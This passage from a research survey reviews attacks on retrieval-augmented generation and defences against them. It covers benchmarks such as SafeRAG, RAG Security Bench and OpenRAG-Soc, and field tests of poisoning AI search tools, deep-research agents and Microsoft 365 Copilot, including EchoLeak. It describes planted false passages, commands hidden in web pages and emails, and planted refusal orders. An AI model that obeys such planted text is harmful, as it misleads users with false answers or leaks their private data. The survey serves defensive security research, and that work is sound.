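where p is the share of documents with valid signatures and ASR₀ is the success rate without the defence. When p = 1, outsiders can't succeed at all. For lower values the formula is doubtful, because it assumes that success falls in proportion to the unsigned share of the corpus. PoisonedRAG needed only five passages per question among millions. If a system still accepts unsigned documents, an attacker may do nearly as well in a corpus that is 90% signed, unless the trust-weighted ranking keeps those passages out of the top-k.

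### Small edits and honest newcomers

The insider who edited existing documents changed one number in each, for example from 1788 to 1789. The edited passages had an average similarity of 0.996 to the originals, and RAGShield runs its insider checks only on new documents. Patil suggests storing a fingerprint of every approved document, so that any later change requires a new signature. This would catch an edit made without approval, but not one made by an insider with the authority to approve it.

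Mohanty and colleagues describe another system, also called RAGShield, which extracts numbers from documents and compares them with a registry built from several sources. It also checks whether a change comes at a time when official updates normally appear. This would help against forged updates, as long as the attacker can't edit the registry.

Patil's check for contradictions could flag legitimate new documents. It flags a new document if its similarity to an authoritative one lies between 0.55 and 0.92, which means the two cover the same topic in different words. Most legitimate documents on the topic fit that description, whether or not they contradict the authoritative one. RAGShield's false-positive rate of 0% was measured on harmless questions, so it may not show how often the system would flag a legitimate new document.

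In the painkiller case, the system might leave out the 3-gram advice even if the specialist society had signed it. RAGShield requires a trust level of at least 0.8 for medical questions and gives that level to official agency publications. It rates institutional reports at 0.6, and a specialist society would probably rank no higher.

If the ingestion software stored the pharmacy comment with the article, the comment would inherit the publisher's trust level, as it would with RA-RAG's source weights. To prevent this, the publisher would have to sign the article without its comments, and the software would have to keep the two separate.

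## Benchmarks and literature counts: how often the problems are tested together

Most researchers who propose a defence test it on a single kind of attack, which they usually choose themselves. A benchmark can test a system more fully by running several kinds of attack on it. SafeRAG, RAG Security Bench and OpenRAG-Soc all combine planted text with injections, and their results show that some defences stop one attack but do little against another, or make it worse. None of the three tests honest disagreement between sources.

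### A filter that removes advertisements and useful details

In *SafeRAG*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) started from Chinese news stories published in August and September 2024. (They are a different team from the one behind *GraphRAG under Fire*.) For each story, a language model wrote a question and picked out eight genuine passages that answer it. The team checked the results by hand and kept 100 questions, then prepared four attacks on each.

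| Attack | Planted text | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Silver noise | True passages that all repeat one part of the answer | Crowd out the rest of the answer |
| Conflict | A genuine passage with a changed detail | Make the answer repeat the false detail |
| Soft advertisement | A genuine passage with a promotion worked into it | Put the promotion in the answer |
| White denial of service | A safety warning that falsely calls the other passages distorted | Make the system refuse to answer |

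The denial-of-service text is an injection because it orders the model to refuse and to keep the warning in place during filtering. Despite its name, the conflict task tests corpus poisoning, since no question has two legitimate answers. In one case, annotators changed a plan to broaden participation in a programme into a plan to narrow it, and the system had to reject the altered version.

The experiments covered four retrievers, two filters and eight generators. The system usually worked from two passages, one of them malicious, but for silver noise it worked from six, three of them malicious.

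No component did best in every test. Hybrid search with a reranker resisted noise better than the other retrievers but was more vulnerable to conflict. SKR, a compressor that condenses the retrieved passages before the generator reads them, removed advertisements and false warnings effectively. But it also removed details the answer needed, which lowered scores under noise and conflict. The other filter did little against advertisements or warnings. Among the generators, Baichuan 13B, a fairly small Chinese model, outperformed the GPT and DeepSeek models. Liang and colleagues suggest that more powerful models may be more sensitive to these attacks.

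They score retrieval with

RA = ½ · (Recall of genuine passages + 1 − Recall of malicious passages)

where recall is the share of the relevant passages that the retriever returns. A retriever that returns everything scores 0.5, and so does one that returns nothing, so the score means little without its two parts.

### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

RAG Security Bench is the broadest of these benchmarks. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks on 15 datasets in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Seven attacks try to produce a particular false answer, three make the system refuse a known question, and three make it refuse any question that contains a trigger. Several members of the team also designed CorruptRAG, one of the 13 attacks.

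The table gives results for four of the attacks on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator. Each cell lists the attack success rate (ASR), then the accuracy. The CorruptRAG results are for its rewritten, more natural version.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Injected false answer | CorruptRAG | Injected refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 27% | 94% / 2% | 88% / 4% | 85% / 15% |
| Reworded question | 62% / 25% | 93% / 1% | 83% / 4% | 88% / 11% |
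| Perplexity filter | 60% / 27% | 94% / 3% | 89% / 4% | 85% / 15% |
| InstructRAG | 57% / 39% | 41% / 54% | 62% / 37% | 7% / 79% |
| Astute RAG | 58% / 39% | 42% / 42% | 69% / 23% | 8% / 78% |
| RobustRAG | 31% / 43% | 28% / 39% | 26% / 46% | 53% / 42% |
| TrustRAG | 5% / 68% | 3% / 72% | 4% / 70% | 1% / 75% |

TrustRAG was the best defence in every column, and it handled both planted falsehoods and injections with one configuration. InstructRAG and Astute RAG stopped most refusals but far fewer false answers, perhaps because a planted refusal contains no evidence for a rival answer. RobustRAG worked better against false answers than against refusals.

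The setup suits TrustRAG, however. PoisonedRAG's passages filled 96% of the top-five places, so RobustRAG lacked the honest majority it needs, while TrustRAG's clustering had many similar passages to find. TrustRAG did much worse in the DenialRAG and Divide and Doubt experiments, which used a single passage or varied the wording.

In most settings, TrustRAG's accuracy was also more than 20% below that of an undefended system that was not under attack. According to the team's logs, TrustRAG's clustering stage often discarded all the retrieved passages, even when every one was genuine. TrustRAG's designers had reported no such loss of accuracy.

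### How the settings change the results

PoisonedRAG's 62% success rate is well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues traced part of the gap to the model that writes the planted text. When they used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose to 84%. They had chosen GPT-4o-mini because the attack cost about $10 per dataset with it, instead of $96. An attacker with a few targets could easily afford GPT-4.1.

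The similarity measure made an even larger difference to two of the trigger attacks. BadRAG succeeded on 35% of Natural Questions targets when the retriever compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores their length, and on 81% when it used the dot product. The same change raised Phantom's success rate from 0% to 97%. A developer who read only the main results could wrongly conclude that Phantom is harmless.

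All ten models in the comparison were vulnerable, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since superseded, was the most resistant to injections. Injecting a false answer succeeded on 65% of questions with Claude and on 83% to 94% with the other models. The CorruptRAG attack still succeeded 79% of the time with Claude.

The team also tested the planted text on more elaborate architectures, and it still worked on many of them, including multimodal systems and agents. It worked less well in multi-turn conversations, where the system rewrites the latest question using the earlier ones and so retrieves different passages. FLARE, a design that retrieves only when the model is unsure of its answer, was also robust, because it often skipped retrieval and relied on what the model had learned in training.

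### Why attacks weakened when more passages were correct

Zhang and colleagues made two larger versions of each dataset, one with 5 correct passages added for every target question and one with 30. The table shows the results on Natural Questions. The percentage in brackets is the share of the top five places that planted passages took.

| Attack | Original dataset | 5 correct passages added | 30 correct passages added |
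|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% (96%) | 11% (48%) | 3% (19%) |
| Injected false answer | 94% (91%) | 16% (20%) | 8% (8%) |
| CorruptRAG | 88% (95%) | 50% (40%) | 20% (17%) |
| Injected refusal | 85% (75%) | 3% (6%) | 2% (2%) |

The added passages pushed planted ones out of the top five, and those that remained appeared alongside more evidence against them. CorruptRAG lost about as many places as PoisonedRAG but kept far more of its success, because its passages describe the correct answer as outdated. On MS-MARCO it still succeeded on 44% of questions after the larger addition.

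The smaller addition was only 500 passages in a corpus of 2.7 million, but the defender knew which questions the attacker had chosen and used the attacker's own technique. A language model wrote the passages to support the right answer, and the team put the target question at the front of each one, as PoisonedRAG does. Ordinary honest pages would probably rank lower. In Rag 'n Roll, the end-to-end test of applications, adding genuine documents helped much less.

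The similar wording may also have triggered TrustRAG's clustering filter, which would explain why TrustRAG lost the most accuracy on the enlarged datasets.

Adding passages for one answer could also push out an honest minority view. In the painkiller case, 30 extra pages with the 4-gram answer might fill all ten places, which would remove both the 8-gram pages and the specialist society's advice to take no more than 3 grams.

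### Commands that readers can't see

OpenRAG-Soc focuses on text that a web page contains but does not display. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with commands hidden in five kinds of places. The attacker controls some pages but doesn't know the system's prompt or the model's parameters. In every configuration, the model is told not to follow instructions in the retrieved text.

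The benchmark includes three defences. Sanitisation strips hidden elements from the page's code, and normalisation removes invisible or deceptive characters. The third defence requires a citation for every sentence of the answer and regenerates any sentence without one. The table gives the share of questions on which the model followed the command.

| Hiding place | No defence | Sanitisation | Normalisation | All three defences |
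|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

The combination worked best wherever the instructions were hidden. Sanitisation added only about 3% to the response time, and sanitisation and normalisation together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points. An automatic detector judged whether the model had followed the hidden instructions. Its results agreed well with those of human raters, although the published counts for that check add up to 1,400 outputs instead of the stated 1,200.

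Guo and Wei also tested 2,350 real blogs, product manuals and forum pages. When they rewrote the commands to be harder to stop, the attack success rate rose from 22.7% to 28.9% with no defence and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all three defences. This is encouraging, but they leave testing against attackers who fully know the prompt to future work.

About half of the remaining failures came from commands in a page's visible text, which sanitisation doesn't remove. The pharmacy comment in the painkiller case is one such command. Requiring citations was the most useful defence against these commands, but it wouldn't stop the false dose, because the system could cite the attacker's page for 8 grams.

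OpenRAG-Soc tests poisoning less thoroughly. It measures how much planted pages disturb the search ranking, using a score based on the position of the first relevant result. Sanitisation and normalisation reduced the disturbance. Guo and Wei did not measure how often the generator then repeated a falsehood, so a good result on their poisoning test is not direct evidence that the answers are accurate.

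Unlike the other benchmarks, PoisonArena tests several attackers competing over the same system. Xu and colleagues say it also compares defences and includes some reworded questions that the attackers haven't seen. If two attackers want different false answers and the system gives only one answer, their success rates can't add up to more than 100%, so a rate of 97% from a test with one attacker can't hold for both.

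### Wrong answers that a defence introduces

A defence changes the answers to many questions, including some the attack had failed to affect. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) measured this by recording four answers to each question, with and without planted passages and, in each case, with and without the defence. The question, the model and its settings stayed the same, so any difference comes from the attack or the defence.

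Let r be the share of answers that contain the attacker's false answer. The letters c and p stand for clean and poisoned passages, and 0 and 1 for the defence switched off and on. Then

N = P − J = r(p,0) − r(p,1)

H = r(c,1) − r(c,0)

Γ = N + H

P is the share of questions on which the defence removed the false answer, and J is the share on which it introduced one. N is the net improvement under attack, H is the harm the defence does when there is no attack, and Γ is how much the defence narrows the gap between poisoned and clean results.

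The main tests used PoisonedRAG on 100 questions from each of two datasets, with Llama 3 8B as the generator. On HotpotQA with one planted passage per question, 60 responses contained the false answer without a defence. TrustRAG removed it from 20 of them but introduced it in 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. Counting only prevented attacks would make it look as if TrustRAG had stopped a third of them. The keyword version of RobustRAG removed the false answer from 15 responses and introduced it in 15 others. With five planted passages, TrustRAG removed it from 65 responses and introduced it in one.

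Γ can also be misleading. For TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one planted passage, N was 0 and H was 12 percentage points, so Γ was 12. The gap narrowed only because the attacker's answer appeared more often in the clean condition. Dahal and Xiong therefore report all three values alongside the final rate.

### How the scoring rule reorders the defences

If an attack counts as successful whenever the answer contains the attacker's words, answers that warn against the falsehood are counted too. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 HotpotQA answers where TrustRAG had changed the result by this measure. It appeared to have prevented errors in 20 and introduced new errors in the other 20. They confirmed 16 of the prevented errors but only 6 of the new ones, because the other 14 answers mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG had therefore done more good than harm on these questions.

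GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer endorsed the falsehood. The table compares the two rules on 100 target questions from Natural Questions, each with one planted passage. The defences are adapted versions that use the same passages and generator.

| Defence | Answers that contain the falsehood | Answers that endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Prompt that urges caution | 70 | 55 |
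| RobustRAG (keywords) | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

RobustRAG looks slightly better than TrustRAG under the word-search rule but clearly worse under the endorsement rule. The cautionary prompt, which a developer might have added as a harmless precaution, makes the result worse under both rules.

The judge agreed with human raters on whether an answer endorsed the falsehood in 64 of the 69 cases where it gave a definite verdict, but it was often uncertain. Vague answers can also lower the endorsement rate. The judge couldn't tell whether TrustRAG's answer was correct for 147 of 200 clean questions from HotpotQA and 139 of 200 from Natural Questions. Dahal and Xiong leave open whether TrustRAG preserves accuracy, but the losses in RAG Security Bench suggest that it may not.

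They also tested detectors that make the system refuse to answer when the retrieval scores look unusual. On HotpotQA, a detector that looks for a large gap between scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of the 96 that used five. A single passage that copies the question probably stands out from the rest, but five such passages have similar scores. Clustering defences are instead weak against a single planted passage.

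A single planted passage was enough to produce the false answer in nearly every successful attack. For comparison, the team designed planted passages that should work only in combination with a genuine one. Of 311 attempts, 27 produced the false answer, but only 7 needed both passages, and no such case occurred with the larger Llama 3.1 70B. In InceptionRAG, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable, but the attacker planted both halves of the combination and refined them against the model.

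The study uses 100 questions per test, and groups of ten questions share planted passages. It shows that a defence can look better or worse depending on which score is used. Because it tests adapted versions of the defences, it can't show which original design is best. It doesn't test prompt injection or honest disagreement between sources.

### Forty-two attacks on the corpus and four defences

Xu and colleagues searched for papers on RAG security from May 2020 to April 2026 and found 17,256 records. After removing duplicates, they used a language model to screen the rest, which left 552 eligible works. Experts selected 132 of these and added three more. The final 135 consist of 64 papers mainly about attacks, 56 about defences and 15 about evaluation.

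The survey sorts each attack by where it begins and each defence by where it acts.

| Point in the system | Attacks that begin there | Defences that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved text and generation | 1 | 21 |
| Access to private content | 16 | 19 |

The list includes only four defences that work on the corpus itself, and it is incomplete because it omits Patil's signature-based RAGShield. Two of the four trace a wrong answer back to the passages that caused it, after the harm is done. The other two, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers, record provenance.

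The real gap is smaller than 42 to 4, because a later control can stop an attack that begins in the corpus. RobustRAG, for example, counts as a generation-stage defence but limits the effect of planted passages. The classification also counts an injection in a document as an attack on the corpus if the attacker starts by planting the document. But a late defence can judge only the text itself, unless an earlier stage has recorded where the text came from.

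The survey's other large gap is in defences against broad attacks on unknown questions or records, which 31 attack papers study but only two defence papers address. Those two, DP-SynRAG and SEAL-Tag, both protect private information, so by the survey's classification none of the 56 defence papers mainly protects the truth of answers across a whole topic. In the evaluation group, only KE-Bench centres on broad attacks, and it also measures a privacy problem, the theft of documents. PoisonArena covers broad attacks in part.

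Xu and colleagues also found that few defences had been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked. They name RobustRAG and the RAGShield that checks numbers against a registry as exceptions. Some designs described earlier, including GuardRAG, CoordGuard and TriShieldRAG, have also been tested this way, and TriShieldRAG failed.

No shared software exists for running any defence against a standard set of attacks, so measured success rates vary between papers even for the same attack with no defence. With five planted passages, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions was 97% in the original paper, 79% in tests by Mohanty and colleagues, and 62% in RAG Security Bench. A defence that reports an attack success rate of 50% has therefore stopped nearly half of the otherwise successful attacks if the baseline is 97%, but only about a fifth if it is 62%. Xu and colleagues specify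 a common test with a slot for each attack and defence, but they don't provide software to run it.

Several limits make the survey's ratios less reliable. Its search ended in April 2026. The language model and the experts may have made mistakes in choosing papers, and requiring English full texts may have left out some research communities. The experts kept only about a quarter of the eligible works, so a different selection could change the ratios. Xu and colleagues say their counts show broad patterns rather than exact measurements.

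Mu and colleagues found a similar emphasis in their review. Data poisoning was the largest category in their chart, at 28.4% of the literature, while general defence frameworks made up 14.9%. Neither review counts how often researchers tested honest disagreement between sources.

### Why the headline numbers can't be ranked

Xu and colleagues compare four well-known evaluations to show why a common ranking would be meaningless.

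| Evaluation | Headline result | Unit | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 97% | Targeted questions that got the attacker's answer | Knows the question and plants five passages |
| Topic-FlipRAG | 0.49 and 0.48 for two models | Average change in the stance of answers | Needs only the topic |
| RobustRAG | 69–71% | Multiple-choice questions with a proven correct answer | Knows the defence and controls one passage |
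| BIPIA | 11.8% on average | Prompts in which the model obeyed a command | Uses fixed commands already in the prompt |

Certified accuracy covers every attack within its limits, whereas an ASR covers only those tested. Subtracting certified accuracy from 100% gives only an upper limit on the strongest attack's success rate. With Llama 2, RobustRAG answered 78% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 69%. The remaining 31% consists of 22% that were wrong even without an attack and 9% that were right but had no guarantee. The strongest attack's success rate could be anywhere from zero to 31%.

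Stance shift averages how far each answer moves, so moving every answer by 0.5 gives the same result as moving half of them by 1 and leaving the rest unchanged. An attack success rate (ASR) would need a cut-off for how far an answer must move to count as a success, and the rate could then differ greatly between the two cases.

### What a combined benchmark would need

The table sets these benchmarks beside others from earlier sections.

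| Benchmark | Planted falsehoods | Honest disagreement | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRAG | Yes | No | Orders to refuse |
| RAG Security Bench | Yes | No | Orders to refuse or give a false answer |
| OpenRAG-Soc | Effect on search rank only | No | Yes |
| BIPIA | No | No | Yes |
| Rag 'n Roll | Yes | No | No commands in the planted text |
| RAGuard benchmark | Misleading posts that nobody wrote for a retriever | No | No |
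| CONFLICTS | Five cases of misinformation | Yes | No |
| RAMDocs | Simple false documents | Several valid answers to ambiguous questions | No |

None of these benchmarks scores all three problems on one configuration, and neither does PoisonArena, which covers competition between attackers. RAG Security Bench comes closest on security and RAMDocs on conflicting sources. Running both on the same system would help, but it would still test the problems one at a time.

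The scoring rules would also have to change, because each question in the security benchmarks has one correct answer. In the painkiller case, a scorer would have to check the answer separately for the main dose, the society's advice, the false dose and the pharmacy.

The matched comparison by Dahal and Xiong could cover this case if each of its four conditions were run with and without the society's two passages, giving eight answers per question. The defence would be responsible if the 3-gram advice disappeared only when the defence was on, and the attack would be responsible if the advice disappeared only when the attackers' pages were present.

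## What happens in deployed products

Unlike most laboratory experiments, field tests on commercial products show whether text planted on a public web page can reach an answer. But outsiders see only the question, the answer and the links, so when a false claim gets through, they usually can't tell whether the search ranking, a filter or the language model failed to stop it.

### An invented hot-dog champion

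In February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search answers repeated the claim, as he reported in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. They did so in less than 24 hours, according to India TV.

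Germain explains in his article, which SoylentNews reposted, that he targeted questions that chatbots' training doesn't cover, so they search the web for answers. His topic also had no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's graph of search interest in it is a flat line, so few people would have asked the question. His demonstration covered only one topic, so it can't give a success rate.

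The publicity may have supplied the missing evidence. On 25 February, an anonymous commenter on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) posted an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that called Germain's article a deliberate fake. This is only an anecdote, and it concerns a different product.

Marketplace mentions a researcher who made up a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones. This should be harder than manipulating answers on a topic few pages cover, since plenty of pages discuss deodorants, but the short note doesn't give the method or the success rate.

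### A made-up concept on ten search tools

Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University ran the most systematic field test, reported in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). They studied ten AI search tools, four mainly for the English-language web and six for the Chinese-language web. In March 2026 they asked each tool 120 questions and recorded which sites it cited. In April they used ordinary accounts to post articles on nine of the most-cited sites.

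Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* lists the three topics the articles covered: the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a concept the team had invented; whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years; and a keyboard that doesn't exist. Each article contained invented names, phrases or numbers that no tool had produced beforehand, so an answer that included one almost certainly drew on the articles. The team then asked five questions per topic every day for a week.

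Of the 1,004 answers, 17.5% linked to one of the posts and 7.5% contained a planted detail. The paper breaks these results down by topic only for answers from the day each tool first cited a post onward. The percentages below cover the whole week and are approximate, because they are calculated as if the answers were split evenly between the topics.

| Topic | Tools that cited a post | Answers that linked to a post | Answers with a planted detail |
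|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 39% | 20% |
| Opinion on programmers | 3 of 10 | 5% | 1% |
| Made-up keyboard | 3 of 10 | 9% | 1% |

The opinion posts competed with a large existing discussion. The keyboard result is more surprising, because nothing else on the web mentioned that keyboard. This may be because the questions asked for comparisons and buying advice, which a tool can give using real keyboards. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause, since the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

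The tools also differed widely. The next table covers the made-up concept, from the first day each tool cited a post.

| Tool | Answers | Linked to a post | Contained a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
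| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |

Perplexity and Yuanbao linked to the posts but never repeated a planted detail, so counting links alone would overstate the attack's effect. An answer can also repeat a planted detail without endorsing the claim, a problem Dahal and Xiong found with word matching in laboratory tests. Qwen cited posts on two of the topics but none on the made-up concept. DeepSeek cited nothing on any of the three topics.

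In a follow-up, the team invented ten more topics and published one post about each on three sites. For nine of the topics, at least one answer linked to a post or contained a planted detail. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% linked to a post and 28.8% contained a planted detail, so the first result wasn't limited to one strange concept.

### Choosing the right site

Liu and colleagues compared sites that the tools cited often with sites they cited rarely or never. They wrote five matched pairs of articles about little-known places and put one article from each pair on each kind of site. The article on the frequently cited site always appeared in answers first. On the other sites, it took at least 20 posts to get any response. Forty posts on the team's own WordPress site got no citations within a week.

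That last result seems to contradict Germain's success with his personal website. His site may have had an advantage because search engines had already indexed it and he is an established journalist. The topics and tools also differed, so the WordPress result doesn't rule out using a personal website.

Publishing more articles on a good site increased citations, but with diminishing returns. Six made-up topics each had a different number of posts on Sohu, a Chinese media site. Citations rose from 24 for the topic with one post to 128 for the topic with 20, though differences between the topics may account for part of the increase.

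For each tool, six to ten of the ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. Some tools also seem to favour their developers' own sites. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's sites, 13.7 times the share those sites received from other tools. Frequent citation is therefore a poor substitute for the provenance records that some laboratory defences rely on.

Companies already sell this kind of influence as "generative engine optimization" (GEO), which means getting a client's content into AI answers. Liu and colleagues paid one provider $14 to promote a fictional research technique. Within 28 minutes, it had published 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had previously posted unrelated commercial content. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated planted details. This single purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often it does.

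The team deleted its 27 original articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the made-up concept during the last four days of the test. A cached copy or an old search index might explain this. Getting a page taken down may therefore not be enough for a company trying to correct a false claim.

### Comments on pages that agents already read

An attacker can also add a comment to a page that is already popular. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies this attack. The Cornell Tech team is separate from the teams behind CorruptRAG and InceptionRAG. A deep-research agent runs many searches and writes a report with citations. Its searches vary, but they often lead to the same few Reddit threads or YouTube videos.

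The attack in this paper ran only in a simulation, although the press covered it in June 2026 as a threat to ChatGPT and Google. The team considered it unethical to post false text on the live web, so they intercepted the search results of three open-source agents and added about 13 words to one frequently retrieved page. The words promoted something fictional, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin.

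If E means that the agent retrieved the altered page and M means that the report named the fictional item, then

P(M) = P(E) · P(M | E)

because no report named the item unless the agent had retrieved the page.

| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Named the item after retrieving it | Named the item, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
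| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The abstract's range of 38% to 51% matches the middle column of results, so it overstates how often the attack succeeds overall. The split is still useful because it separates retrieval failures from generation failures, which outsiders can't do for a commercial product.

For those products, Zhang and colleagues counted only citations. Sites with user-generated content supplied 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but 0.4% of those in OpenAI Deep Research's. Gemini may therefore be more exposed to this kind of attack, but the figures don't show that a planted comment would have changed its reports. OpenAI's agent may also have read such pages without citing them.

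The defences have familiar weaknesses. A perplexity filter would remove real comments before the planted sentences, because the planted sentences were more fluent. Blocking user-generated sites stopped the attack and lowered Co-STORM's average quality rating only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but Zhang and colleagues warn that this rating may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. In the painkiller case, blocking the comment would remove the pharmacy but leave the attacker's two websites.

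After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said that people were already planting content there to influence AI answers, and they changed the forum's rules. Antipov (2026) reports in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit") that Reddit responded that it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns and may ask the owners of suspicious accounts to prove they are human.

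### Making an honest page disappear

An attacker can also influence an answer by hiding the evidence against it. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes an attack that adds a short string to an existing page, for example through a comment, so that retrievers stop returning that page.

The attacker doesn't know the user's question or have access to the retriever, so they use another language model, g, as a stand-in. The aim is to find the edited document d′ that solves

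min over d′ of max over X of sim(g(d′), g(X))

Here X is any question on the document's topic and sim is the similarity between embeddings. The method alternates between adjusting the added string to make the document less similar to a set of sample questions and adjusting the questions to make them more similar to the document. This prepares the string for questions the attacker hasn't seen. Li and colleagues report that the same string worked against several retrievers on benchmark datasets. They did not test a commercial search product, which would also use keywords, links and other signals.

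If this attack removed enough of the guideline pages from the painkiller results, voting defences would lose the honest majority they need.

### Fake shops, phone numbers and company histories

In August 2026, the security company Netcraft published a test in which it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the login pages of banks and large shops. The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск* ("Hackers broke AI search"), reports that malicious addresses appeared in 1.7% of the answers and made up 0.28% of the links.

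That is about 49 answers, or one in 59. One answer presented a fake shop as the official site of Kohl's, the American department store. In another, Copilot's first link led to a page that imitated the Wells Fargo login. Perplexity did worst overall. Even a low rate can cause serious harm, because someone who asks for a login page is probably about to type a password.

Netcraft's figures come closest to measuring how often ordinary questions lead to harmful answers, but they cover only one type of question. They also don't show how many of the malicious sites had used GEO. Some may have appeared because the search index hadn't yet removed them.

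Planting false company contact details where chatbots will find them works in much the same way. Reports in September 2026 called the practice "Dark Sourcery". BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* also mentions scammers who got fraudulent contact information into Google's AI answers. A small company's support number may appear on only one or two genuine pages, so a few false listings could outnumber them.

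In other incidents, whoever made the website may not have been targeting AI. ProPublica's *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* describes an oil storage company whose website claimed more than 850 employees and an industry award. The reporters found dead phone numbers, no trace of the executives they looked up, and signs that an AI website builder had written the text. Google's AI Overview nevertheless named the company as a notable recipient of the award.

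In *The AI Slop Loop* (Search Engine Journal, 2026), search specialist Lily Ray recounts asking Perplexity for industry news in 2025. Perplexity described a Google update that never happened, citing two blogs with AI-generated articles. Other sites repeated the story, and later ChatGPT and Google's AI search did too. Ray suspects that automated publishers copy each other's errors until they look well supported. A defence that counts agreeing sources would have trouble detecting such errors, even though nobody had coordinated the pages.

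### Private document stores

Outsiders may be able to put text into the corpus of a company's internal assistant, even though the assistant doesn't depend on the open web. Two studies of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's emails and files, show different ways to do this.

In ConfusedPilot, published in 2024, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin acted as an insider who could add a document to a shared folder. The document they added combined false business figures with a prompt injection telling Copilot to prefer it over other documents. Copilot then gave the false figures, although the correct ones were also in the document store.

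EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, could be exploited by an outsider. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, the instructions could make Copilot send private information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

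EchoLeak is unusual because the researchers traced the failure through several components. The injection detector missed the instructions, the retriever placed an outsider's email beside confidential files, and the controls on outgoing links let the data leave. Stopping the attack at any one of these steps could have prevented the leak. But neither study shows how often such attacks succeed across companies, and Microsoft has since changed the product.

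### What providers say about their defences

On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in Google Search. According to India TV, the company presented this as an explanation of existing rules. Google's guide for website owners says that seeking inauthentic mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because its systems favour high-quality content and block spam. The Fudan tests predate the clarification, so they can't show whether enforcement has improved since.

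Google also told Germain that its ranking systems keep search results "99% spam-free". Even if that is true on average, the results for obscure questions could be much worse. If half the results were spam for 2% of questions, and none were spam for the rest, the average would still be 99% spam-free.

OpenAI told Germain that it takes steps to disrupt and expose covert attempts to influence its tools. Both companies said they warn users about mistakes. India TV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not describe their anti-spam methods when asked, although researchers have noticed chatbots adding warnings and avoiding some questionable sites. Liu and colleagues sent their findings to all ten providers. Six, including OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, acknowledged the findings and said they would consider them in future development.

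Some evidence suggests that the hidden defences work against older tricks. Antipov cites another Fudan study in which AI search systems blocked 99.78% of ordinary search-spam techniques. However, methods designed for AI search doubled the chance of manipulated text reaching the answer.

Companies have a reason to keep their designs secret, since attackers could use the details to evade filters. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from connecting a result to a design. Grok repeated planted details far more often than Perplexity, and the cause could be its search engine, its prompt, its model or the number of pages it reads. The test therefore doesn't show that one published defence works better than another.

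### Why field rates are lower than laboratory rates

PoisonedRAG succeeded on 97% of its Natural Questions targets when the attacker planted five passages, and on about half when only one of the five retrieved passages was false. Only 7.5% of answers in the Fudan test contained a planted detail. Most laboratory attacks put the text directly into the corpus, while the Fudan figure also counts answers from the days before a search engine found the posts and answers from tools that never cited them.

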